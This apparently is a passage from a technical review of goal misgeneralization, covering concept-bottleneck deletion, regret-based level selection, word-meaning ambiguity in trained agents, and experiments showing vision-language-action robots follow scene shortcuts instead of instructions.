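Deleting the opponent worked in Pong partly because the agent still had the ball's position, which was all it needed. Image classifiers are a harder test. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to delete misleading concepts from models that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The models tend to rely on the background, because waterbirds in the training pictures usually appear in front of water. One type of model, PIP-Net, uses patches of training images as its concepts. The other, a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, scores each picture against words such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak".

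The table gives each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background that it found hardest.

| Treatment | Image-patch concepts | Word concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Delete the misleading concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Delete them, then retrain on the same data | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Delete them, then retrain on reweighted and altered pictures | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Deletion alone helped one type of model slightly and harmed the other, which had few concepts and had depended heavily on the deleted ones. When retrained on the original data, the word-based model adopted new background concepts. In one example, it replaced "beach", "harbor" and "lake" with "sea" and "water" for waterbirds, and "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo" for landbirds. Using the background still improved accuracy on the training data, and the list still contained words for it.

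The best treatment changed the data by giving more weight to pictures in which bird and background didn't match and by mixing misleading features into other pictures, such as bamboo behind a waterbird. Both types of model improved on average, though the word-based model's gains varied widely between sessions. If every waterbird in the training set had been in front of water, there would have been no mismatched pictures to reweight, and only the altered pictures could have separated the two features.

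In these experiments the substitute concepts were visible, and someone could delete them too. The value of a concept with a harmless-sounding name may also carry information about a deleted feature, and inspecting the names would not reveal this.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to know the proxy goal in advance. It looks for training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, which can include levels where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different actions. Such levels must be available for training, and the reward must be reliable in them. Deleting a concept requires neither, but someone has to recognize the proxy. CoinRun's designers could have used either method, but if the coin had been against the end wall in every available level, they would have needed someone to recognize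 the proxy.

### Letting a model name the concepts

Finding the right concepts for each game takes experts a lot of work, and later researchers have tried to automate it. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can do this in several ways.

One way to get named concepts is to label ones that people have already chosen. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o label a few hundred or a few thousand game images, and trained the bottleneck on those labels. The agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid worlds, but less than 25% in Pong, Boxing and a pole-balancing task. In Pong, 87% of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, partly because each concept had hundreds of possible values and some, such as speed, required several frames to determine. With correct labels, the same method came close to the maximum reward in all five environments. Much stronger models now exist and may label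 these games better, but a perfect label for the opponent's position would have made the Pong shortcut easier to learn.

A vision-language model can also choose the concepts. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o named the features that should matter in a game, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote code to measure them. The researchers asked each model 50 times and kept the most common answer. For Skiing, the features included the next pair of flags, the nearest tree, and the skier's position and horizontal speed. A decision tree then learned to act on the features through reinforcement learning. In Skiing and two other environments, the decision trees performed almost as well as networks given the raw images. The paper reports only scores and doesn't directly test whether people can understand the decision trees.

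Having a language model list the concepts might help against a proxy with no plausible connection to the task, because the model would have no reason to include it. But a Pong player could plausibly watch the opponent, so a model would probably include the opponent, as the human designers did. Choosing concepts this way then raises the same difficulties as having GPT-4 choose masks for robots, except that people can read the finished tree.

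*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model only during training. The model picked out the objects mentioned in a task description, and the robot's policy had to reconstruct them as an extra task, much as Lampinen's agents had to predict explanations. The policy also earned a bonus based on how accurately it reconstructed them, which directed its exploration towards those objects. The method succeeded in 80% of attempts at a task with a real robot arm, but that success rate doesn't show which goal the robot learned.

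### Choosing concepts by their effect on reward

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automated a different part of the work. Given a long list of yes-or-no concepts, their algorithm picks the few that an agent needs. It tries to avoid giving two situations the same description if they call for different actions. The distance between situations s and s′ is

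D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|,

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s. Let ε be the largest distance between any two situations that the chosen concepts fail to distinguish. Then the best policy that uses only those concepts loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy overall, where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, this limit is 20,000ε, so the guarantee is weak unless ε is tiny. In practice the algorithm did well. When the concept values were perfect, it earned more reward than three simpler methods in four of five environments. Pong was the exception.

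Raman and colleagues' list for Pong has 228 concepts, including the position and velocity of the opponent's paddle. The algorithm compares situations sampled from the agent's own play, where "the ball is in the upper half" and "the opponent is in the upper half" will nearly always be both true or both false. The two concepts therefore distinguish nearly the same pairs of situations, and the formula gives the algorithm almost no basis for choosing the ball over the opponent. Raman and colleagues judged the chosen concepts by reward and by how much the agent improved when someone corrected wrong concept values, and neither measure separates the ball from the opponent. A person who deletes the opponent concepts uses knowledge from outside the training data, which isn't available to an algorithm that selects concepts by their effect on training reward.

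Other recent studies test whether concepts affect what an agent does. In *Prism* (2026), an agent that plays the board game Go assigns each position to one of a set of concepts. When the researchers replaced the moves associated with one concept with random legal moves, the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100% to 51.8%, although that concept was active in only 15.4% of positions. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), teams of agents in a combat game learned concepts without labels, and the researchers named them afterwards by finding which input mattered most to each. Switching a concept on or off changed the win rate much more for some concepts than for others.

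Such interventions show that the agent uses a concept, but not that it should, and the opponent's position in Pong would have passed the same test. A named bottleneck also allows a more informative intervention. Someone could change the number for the opponent's height, leave the ball's height alone and watch which way the paddle moves. The paddle's direction would show which object the agent was following, which the test with a motionless opponent left unclear. This would be a deconfounded test that doesn't require a new version of the game.

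## The sceptical view that words inherit the ambiguity of the training data

Deleting the opponent from the Pong agent's inputs worked because people had written the code that located the opponent, which fixed the meaning of "opponent" in advance. When a network learns its words during training, their meanings aren't guaranteed to be fixed in this way. If it learns them from the same data that confounded its goal, the words may be as ambiguous to it as the reward.

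The sceptical case combines three claims. First, training may give an agent no incentive to use its instructions. Second, a word learned from confounded examples has an ambiguous meaning. Third, when agents with language generalize well, the cause may be the variety of their training rather than the language.

### An instruction that the scene gives away

Suppose a robot trains in two kitchens, each with a mug and a plate on the counter. In the blue kitchen the instruction is always "Pick up the mug", and in the white kitchen it is always "Pick up the plate". The instruction ℓ is then a function of the observation o, so ℓ = f(o). Take any policy π that reads the instruction, and define another policy that doesn't:

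π′(a | o) = π(a | o, f(o)).

Because ℓ equals f(o) throughout training,

π′(a | o) = π(a | o, ℓ)

for every action a. The two policies take the same actions with the same probabilities, so they earn the same reward, and more training in these kitchens can't favour one over the other. They differ when someone in the blue kitchen asks for the plate. A robot that follows instructions picks up the plate, and one that has learned to go by the colour of the kitchen picks up the mug.

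In the extreme case, designers could add the same sentence, "Get the coin", to every CoinRun level. Then f would be a constant, and an agent that ran to the right would still earn the full reward. Adding words to confounded training therefore doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity.

A few exceptions, where the scene doesn't determine the instruction, may not be enough to make a policy use the instruction either. Suppose the scene determines the instruction in 95% of cases, and two instructions are equally likely in the other 5%. A policy that ignores the instruction and guesses in those 5% succeeds in 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5% of cases. Training that ends a few percentage points short of a perfect success rate could easily produce such a policy.

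Like the impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues, this argument shows what can happen but not what usually does. The word "mug" might be easier for a network to use than the colour of the walls, and the network would then learn to follow the instruction. Whether it does depends on the network and what it learned beforehand, so researchers have tested pretrained robot models directly.

A small experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) gives some idea of what happens when an explicit goal input doesn't fully specify the goal. They built a simple environment where designers could specify some goals, but not others, through an input to the agent. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment acted as unintended instructions,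 determining which goal an agent pursued.

Designers can avoid redundancy in a dataset. Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, trained agents to find their way around buildings using the Room-2-Room dataset, which has 14,025 training instructions for 61 environments, or about 230 each. An agent that knows only the building can therefore infer little about where to go. Zhou and Small added more instructions by letting the agent wander and having a second network describe its route, and they found that this variety helped the agent follow new instructions. They also trained a policy on the experts' routes without any instructions and used it to generate plausible routes in new buildings. Designers can use the same kind of policy to check for redundancy. If it does nearly as well as a policy that reads the instructions, the data gives an agent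 little incentive to learn to use them.

### What an agent takes "dax" to mean

An agent that does use its instructions still has to learn what the words mean. The philosopher W.V.O. Quine illustrated the difficulty with a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean the rabbit, part of the rabbit, or its running. Psychologists have proposed that children narrow down the options with built-in or learned preferences, and *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists several. For example, children tend to assume that a new word refers to a whole object, and to the object's shape rather than its colour.

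Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, ran the classic test of the shape preference on agents that started with no language. In each episode, an agent saw two rotating objects at the end of a simulated room and received a single word. It earned 10 points for bumping into the object that matched the word and lost 10 for bumping into the other. Ordinary shape words went with objects of any colour, and colour words with objects of any shape, so the training separated the two features for those words.

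For a few nonsense words, it didn't. "Dax", for example, always referred to a black pencil, and the agent never saw anything else that was black or a pencil. In the test, the agent was given the word "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. The ambiguity is the same as in the yellow-line maze, but here it is in the meaning of a word.

The agent's choice depended on which other words it had learned:

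| Words learned alongside "dax" | Preferred meaning |
|---|---|
| 8 colours, no shapes | Colour |
| 8 colours, 8 shapes | Colour |
| 20 shapes, no colours | Shape |

The examples of "dax" were equally uninformative in all three cases, because a black pencil fits "black" exactly as well as it fits "pencil". In the terms used earlier, p(meaning | examples) ∝ p(examples | meaning) × p(meaning), so the prior determined which meaning the agents learned. That prior came from the rest of their vocabulary and from how they processed images. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour won in the balanced case because the pixels encode colour directly, whereas the network has to work out shape. They report results for the best five of 16 copies of each agent, so we can learn little from them about how much individual agents vary.

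The preference for shape is also easy to produce with suitable data. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* found it in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hill and colleagues attribute the preference to the labels, which distinguish many more shapes than colours. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) reports that simple networks can acquire it from fairly few categories and examples. The preference developed alongside early word learning in those networks, as it does in young children.

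If designers taught an agent with a balanced vocabulary the new word "line" in the yellow-line maze, it would probably take the word to mean "yellow". At the test it would go to the yellow gem, following its instruction as it had learned it. The agent's prior would already have determined this choice, so learning the word would not change it.

### An agent told to avoid a box

Ambiguity also affects words that determine how other words combine, such as "not". Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent to follow instructions such as "find a box" and "find a not box" in a room with two objects. The agent learned the positive instruction for every object but the negative one for only some. They then tested it on negative instructions for the remaining objects, where guessing would give an accuracy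 of 0.5.

| Objects used in negative training instructions | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new negative instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

When trained with six objects, the agent followed every training instruction, but if told to find something other than a particular new object, it went to that object more often than not. The researchers suspect that it had learned "not box" as a name for the other objects in its training set, rather than a general concept of negation. Treating "not box" as a name causes no errors with six training objects but is harder to keep up with a hundred. Even with a hundred, the agent got more than a fifth of the new instructions wrong, which would be a serious failure rate for an instruction such as "not the child's medicine".

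The agent with the best training score had the worst understanding of "not". As with rewards, performance on training instructions doesn't show which of several meanings an agent has learned.

### Learning a reward from instructions

The agents described so far learned what words meant while learning to act. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) separated the two. One network, the reward model, learned to predict whether a situation satisfied an instruction. The policy learned to act by earning a reward of 1 whenever the reward model gave success a probability above one half.

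The reward model's positive examples were pairs of an instruction and a finished arrangement of blocks in a small grid world. Its negative examples came from the policy's own attempts. As the policy improved, more of those attempts succeeded, so the researchers discarded the 75% that looked most successful.

With 990 possible instructions, such as "put a red circle above a blue square", the policy reached 99.5% success, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on the true reward. When the researchers held out 10% of the instructions, the agent did as well on those as on the ones it had trained on. It needed more than 100,000 examples for its best performance and reached 60% with 8,000.

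The researchers then changed the physics so that red squares could not move. This ruled out some of the solutions the policy had learned, but nearly all instructions could still be carried out. Success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. When they trained the policy further in the new conditions using the frozen reward model, success rose to 69.3%. Knowledge of what an instruction requires had transferred to the new conditions better than knowledge of how to carry it out, though the recovery was far from complete.

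*From Language to Goals* (2019) supports the same division of labour. Its reward function, learned from commands and demonstrations, worked for new tasks and in entirely new scenes, whereas a policy trained to map commands directly to actions did poorly. The method required full knowledge of how the environment responds to each action. Zhou and Small point out that its performance dropped significantly when the agent had to learn by trial and error instead.

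These results favour using language to define the reward, but the sceptic's objection remains because the reward model also has to learn its words from examples. Bahdanau and colleagues had to choose whether "above" meant anywhere above or immediately above, and they arbitrarily chose immediately above. The model learned this sense because the examples followed it. A user who meant anywhere above could not have conveyed that with the word alone.

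In another task, the instruction named a shape to build out of blocks. The researchers' program produced examples in every position, rotation, reflection and colour, so the position and rotation of an L did not affect what its instruction meant. The agent built the right shape in 92% of trials with four blocks but only 24% of trials with eight, where blocks of another colour got in its way.

All these agents date from a time when researchers usually taught words from scratch in the environment where the agent would use them. More recent systems often start from a language model. Pouplin, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning*, used reinforcement learning on recorded data to find good actions for a set of training goals, then fine-tuned a language model on those actions. The resulting policy could pursue goals outside its training set. The language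 model on its own failed at even simple tasks with several steps because it lacked knowledge of how the environment worked, but it did not have to learn what "red" and "box" mean from that environment. This considerably weakens the claim about ambiguous words, but it does not affect the redundancy argument, since a policy can ignore a word whose meaning it has learned.

### Moving the coin

The remaining sceptical claim is that varied training data, rather than language, is what reduces goal misgeneralization. The simplest evidence is that Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it in CoinRun without using any language. They trained several agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place. Random placement in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more randomization helped further.

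Because the original levels had varied layouts, the agents had learned to get through levels they had never seen. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so this variety left the goal ambiguous.

Varying the right feature doesn't always work so quickly. In the maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. The mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though doing so no longer reliably led it to the cheese.

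Hill, Lampinen and colleagues tested the role of variety more directly by keeping the instructions the same and changing what the agent saw. In one task, the agent had to place objects on a bed after training with only three of ten objects. In another, it had to find objects described by new combinations of colour and shape, such as "a red ball".

| Task | Agent's experience | Accuracy on new combinations |
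|---|---|---|
| Put an object on the bed | Grid seen from above | 0.40 |
| | Grid with the view centred on the agent | 0.60 |
| | 3D room in first person | 0.63 |
| Find an object by colour and shape | One still image per instruction | 0.80 |
| | Moving around a 3D room | 1.00 |

Training accuracy was at least 0.93 in every row. An agent that moves around sees each object from many angles and distances, which the researchers compare to having a larger training set. The centred view probably helped because it always shows the agent in the same place in the image. The words were identical across conditions in both tasks, so they couldn't have caused the differences.

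They also compared agents with and without language. A grid contained four objects of one kind and four of another, and the agent earned a point for each object of the correct kind. One agent was given the name of that kind, such as "red square". The other had to pick an object and use the result to guide its later picks. The researchers counted only episodes where the first pick was right, so that both agents had the information they needed. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent without language performed well above chance. At first it scored somewhat lower than the agent with language, but the gap was similar on familiar combinations and became negligible with more training.

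Hill and colleagues conclude that language may not play a significant role in this kind of generalization. Their task fairly tests whether words help an agent treat colour and shape as separate features, but it doesn't test confounded goals, because the incorrect objects always differed from the correct ones in just one of the two features. The agent therefore had to attend to both to earn the reward.

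### Searching for the levels that matter

If variety in training levels prevents goal misgeneralization, the next problem is finding the right variety. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares two ways of choosing training levels. One is ordinary randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution. The other searches for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its reward falls far short of the best possible.

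The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy that pursues the proxy there can lose a substantial amount of the intended reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, training may return this policy. The calculation has the same form for an instruction that is rarely informative.

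A minimax regret policy makes its largest regret in any level as small as possible. If the agent can see which level it is in, a perfect policy has no regret in any level, so a policy within ε of the optimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. Its average regret over any mixture of those levels is therefore also at most ε, however often the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour.

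The experiments used three grid worlds. In the first, cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to go to the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of levels that distinguished the true goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary randomization, agents pursued the wrong goal unless that share was about 10% in the corner and keys environments, or about 1% in the dish environment. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

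In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods succeeded when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the training levels, and some succeeded with a smaller share. These methods store levels where the agent's regret is high and train on them again. The most flexible method also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. When given the exact best reward for each level, it avoided goal misgeneralization in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

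Outside such simple mazes, the best possible reward is usually unknown, so a more realistic version used the highest reward the agent had earned in the level. In the keys environment, this made the most flexible method worse than ordinary randomization. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so an agent rarely earns a high reward by luck, and the method underestimates how much better the agent could do. When the share of distinguishing levels is zero, the methods can succeed only if their edits can create some.

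For the sceptic, these are strong results, because they show that training can remove an unsuspected proxy with no words at all.

### Which feature wins, and when

Brown and Young found in maze experiments that the order of training matters as well as its content. They trained 298 agents, some of them in mazes that also contained a distractor object that earned no reward.

The agents' choices between pairs of objects were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and predicted choices with

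P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.7% of the time. Nothing in training had required the agents to rank objects they had never seen together.

Some features influenced the scores much more than others. The cross shape had the strongest influence and black the weakest. A feature that appeared in both goals became more valuable and kept the agent from learning to value the new feature in the second goal. For example, an agent that learned to seek a red cross and then a red ring would value rings less than if its first goal had not been red. When two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably.

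Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history alone. Their model uses a few numbers to describe an agent, such as how much it values each feature, and adjusts them step by step in whatever direction would earn more reward in training. The model also predicted well for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to.

None of these agents received any language, so applying the results to words is speculative. But if a feature the agent already values can keep it from learning a new one, it could also keep the agent from learning to use an instruction that designers introduce late in training. An agent that already goes for yellow things earns full reward without learning to use the word "line". Designers who want an instruction to influence the goal would do better to include it from the start.

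### An agent that may not see the coin

Words also need something in the network to refer to. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, which tested whether a CoinRun agent could avoid mistakes by asking for help. The agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. In test levels with the coin elsewhere, it could hand over control for a step to an expert, another agent trained with coins in random positions.

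They first let the agent ask whenever it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and asking when an observation looked unusual did about as well as asking at random.

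To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the image of the game, and it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the image, and it asked less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

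This is plausible, because a coin that is always next to the end wall gives the agent no information beyond what the wall provides. But the evidence is indirect. A policy might ask near ledges because that strategy is easier to learn, even if some information about the coin is available. Langosco and colleagues also found that agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to locate the coin from the agent's internal activations.

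If Trinh and colleagues are right, this agent has no representation of the coin for the instruction "Get the coin" to refer to. Adding the instruction after training would not help until further training had changed how the network processes images. Neither would connecting a language model to the agent's last layer, placing a concept bottleneck on top of that layer, or trying to find and edit the agent's goal. Designers would also have a reason to train on explanations, because doing so penalizes a network for discarding the features the explanations mention. A network pretrained on captioned images probably starts with some representation of coins, although later training on a task where coins don't matter could weaken it.

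### What a sentence can still add

The main reply to the sceptic is that no training set can separate every pair of features. Ten features that always occur together form 45 pairs, and someone has to build situations that separate the right feature from the other nine. A sentence that names the right feature excludes the other nine at once. Some situations are also too expensive or dangerous to build, and regret-based training can't help when no distinguishing levels are available.

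*Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language* makes a similar case for image classifiers, such as one that identifies birds by their background. Avoiding such mistakes requires information beyond the labelled data. Researchers have usually supplied it by labelling the misleading features or collecting more balanced examples, which can take nearly as much work as building the original dataset. A correction in words takes much less work. Designers can also use language to work out which data to collect, as in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, where GPT-4 identified that the cheese was always in the same corner.

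The sceptic can answer that the sentence works only if the agent already understands it, and that this understanding came from varied data. This is true, but the variety doesn't have to be in the task where the goal is ambiguous. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent with lifting instructions that named only an object's colour ("lift a green object") and finding instructions that named either its colour or its shape ("find a pencil"). When lifting instructions then named a shape, as in "lift a pencil", the agent lifted the right object with almost perfect accuracy. It had learned what "pencil" refers to from the finding task and could use the word in the lifting task.

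The strongest claim, that variety alone explains the effect, also conflicts with the confounded odd-one-out experiment, where only the explanations differed between groups.

An instruction can therefore settle an ambiguous goal only under two conditions. The agent must have learned the words in a setting that separates their possible meanings, and its training must include scenes where different instructions call for different actions. In the yellow-line maze, designers could meet the first condition by teaching "line" and "yellow" in other rooms, with lines of many colours. They could meet the second by adding a blue gem to the maze and sometimes asking for that instead. The agent would then have to read its instructions, and it would know what "line" means without having seen a red line in the maze.

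## Whether the instruction or the scene decides what a robot does

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) should meet the first of these conditions from the start, because the vision-language models inside them have already learned from captioned images what "mug" and "red" refer to. The robot data they train on next determines whether they also have to use their instructions. VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, but several goals can fit the same demonstrations, just as several can earn the same reward. Researchers have tested VLAs on far more tasks and objects than the earlier agents, so these experiments are the largest test so far of whether an instruction determines what an agent pursues.

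### From a sentence to a movement

A VLA receives camera images and a sentence such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". It divides the images into patches and the sentence into short pieces, and represents each patch or piece as a list of numbers called a token. The layers of the network then apply attention, which lets each token take in information from others. The token for "milk", for example, can use information from the patches that show the carton.

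There are two common ways to turn tokens into movements. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, divided the range of possible movements into bins and added a new token for each bin to a vision-language model's vocabulary. The model then generates movements in the same way as it generates text. The model pi-0.5 uses flow matching instead, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. It starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them:

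A ← A + δ × v(A, images, instruction)

Here A is a short series of movements, δ is the size of each adjustment, and v is the direction of adjustment the network predicts. After several adjustments, A is a series the robot can carry out. In the tests, pi-0.5 produced ten movements at a time. The robot carried out the first five, and then pi-0.5 produced ten more from new images.

With either method, training adjusts the network until its movements match the demonstrated ones. A typical input contains dozens of language tokens and hundreds or thousands of image tokens. If the images are enough to predict the right movement, the network can match the demonstrations without using the instruction.

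### Taking the instruction away

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tested three VLAs on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with the usual instructions and with none.

| Model | Success with instructions | Success without | Success without, where one scene serves many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| pi-0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
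| pi-0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

The last column covers LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks that share one scene. A robot that always did the same task would score 10%. In the other three groups, a robot can usually identify the task from the arrangement of objects, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded at 83% to 98% of those tasks with no instruction. A score of 97% with instructions is therefore weak evidence that a model follows them.

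These models always received an instruction in training, so Pi-0 may have scored low without one either because it relies on instructions or because the unfamiliar input disrupted it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, avoided this problem by training a model without instructions from the beginning. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. On LIBERO, it reached at least 86% in the three groups where the scene reveals the task, but only 9.8% on LIBERO-Goal, where the model with instructions reached 97.4%.

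That 97.4% shows ordinary training can produce a model that uses its instructions when the data requires it. Lian and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on two large collections of real robot recordings and tested them in unfamiliar simulated scenes. The model without instructions almost never succeeded, even though it fit its training data reasonably well. The ordinary model succeeded 55.2% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with their stronger statement that such models effectively ignore language.

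### Asking for something else

A counterfactual instruction asks a robot to do something that is feasible in a scene but differs from what it learned to do there. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks for familiar LIBERO scenes and ran each 50 times. They recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether the robot completed the request, and whether it completed the scene's original training task instead.

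| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the request | Completed the training task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| pi-0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| pi-0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

The behaviour in the last column is much like that in CoinRun. In about six of ten trials, pi-0.5 skilfully carried out a task it had not been told to do.

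Some of the requests were hard for other reasons, because 15 of the tasks involved objects that the models had never seen during fine-tuning. To measure how much the old task interfered, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up from another 15 tasks and kept the instructions the same. Averaged over three models, the robots then touched the named object 64.4% of the time instead of 39.0%, and completed the request 40% of the time instead of 20%. So they could do at least twice as many of these tasks as they completed with the old object in view.

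The same thing happened with a real arm. Pi-0.5 learned from 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. It went to the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left cup and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right. It lifted the middle cup successfully every time. In another task, the robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When asked to move only the apple, it often moved the banana too.

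### When the words retrieve a place

Fang and colleagues attribute these failures to the scene overriding the instruction. Zhang and colleagues found a second cause. In a LIBERO task, the milk is always in about the same place during training, so a robot could use its instruction every time and still have learned that "milk" means whatever is in that place.

To tell these apart, they put the robot in a familiar scene and asked for an object it had learned to pick up in a different scene. The gripper might first close on the target of the scene's usual task, at the place where the named object had stood in its own training scene, or on the named object itself.

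| Model | Usual target of this scene | Named object's old place | Named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| pi-0 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| pi-0-FAST | 2% | 96% | 0% |
| pi-0.5 | 18% | 79% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. Changing the instruction did not change where OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went. It did redirect the three pi models, but to a memorized location. An ordinary success rate would have hidden this difference because it would have been close to zero for all six models.

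In a second test, the instruction stayed the same, but the object it named swapped places with another object. Five of the models closed the gripper at the old place in 796 of 800 trials and never on the named object. Pi-0.5 reached the named object in 42 of 200 trials.

The two accounts of pi-0.5 are compatible because the tests differ. Many of Fang and colleagues' instructions name objects that had appeared only in the background during training. The model had no earlier location to associate with those words, so it probably defaulted to the scene's usual task.

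Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found the same thing by watching what pi-0.5 did in 381 altered trials. It followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of them, did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27%, and made no coherent movement in 4%. The share of familiar behaviour rose to 87% when they excluded two kinds of change for which that behaviour might still have been right. The robot adjusted its reach when the researchers moved its target by 10 centimetres, so it hadn't just memorized a path. But when they swapped two objects and also shifted them, it followed the object now near the target's old place in all nine trials.

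Chen and colleagues describe two policies that could both fit the demonstrations. A grounded policy finds what the words refer to in the current scene and acts on that. The other policy works like a lookup table:

π(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ))

where a is the movement, s the scene, ℓ the instruction, and k(ℓ) the training instruction most similar to ℓ. If each instruction always goes with nearly the same movement in training, the lookup policy imitates the demonstrations as well as the grounded one. This is the redundancy problem in reverse, with the scene rather than the instruction as the input that the policy can do without. (A real VLA is less extreme than the formula, since it uses the image to adjust its movements.)

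*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different kind of request. It tested whether current VLAs follow instructions about how to carry out a task, such as corrections during a movement, and found them consistently weak at this. It suggests that language may serve mainly to identify the task.

### Cutting the two pathways

If pi-0.5 goes to the object's old place, it might have lost the ability to find the object, or it might find the object and go elsewhere anyway. After moving the object, Zhang and colleagues first measured the attention from the tokens of its name to the image patches showing it. In pi-0.5, this attention was 6.4 times the average for the image, while in pi-0 it was slightly below average. But attention shows only where information could flow, and the importance maps for Pong have the same limit.

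They therefore interfered with the network directly. The instruction can affect pi-0.5's movements through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, image tokens take in information from the instruction, and movement tokens then take in information from the image tokens. In the direct pathway, movement tokens take in information from the instruction itself. The researchers cut each pathway by masking it, which prevents one group of tokens from attending to another, and left the model's weights, the images and the instruction unchanged.

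The table shows where the gripper first closed in 200 trials with a moved object. The count of reaches is strict because it excludes two tasks in which the moved object happened to be where another task's target had been in training.

| Pathway cut | Reached the moved object | Closed at its old place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 86 |

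The same instruction steered the arm toward the object through the image and toward the object's previous location through the direct pathway. Cutting the direct pathway more than doubled the reaches to the object without any new training, so the model already had information about the right target and was partly using it.

This conflict was not visible in familiar scenes. When every object was in its usual place and the direct pathway was cut, the robot reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials. Both pathways lead to the same spot in these scenes, and nothing in training required the robot to favour one over the other.

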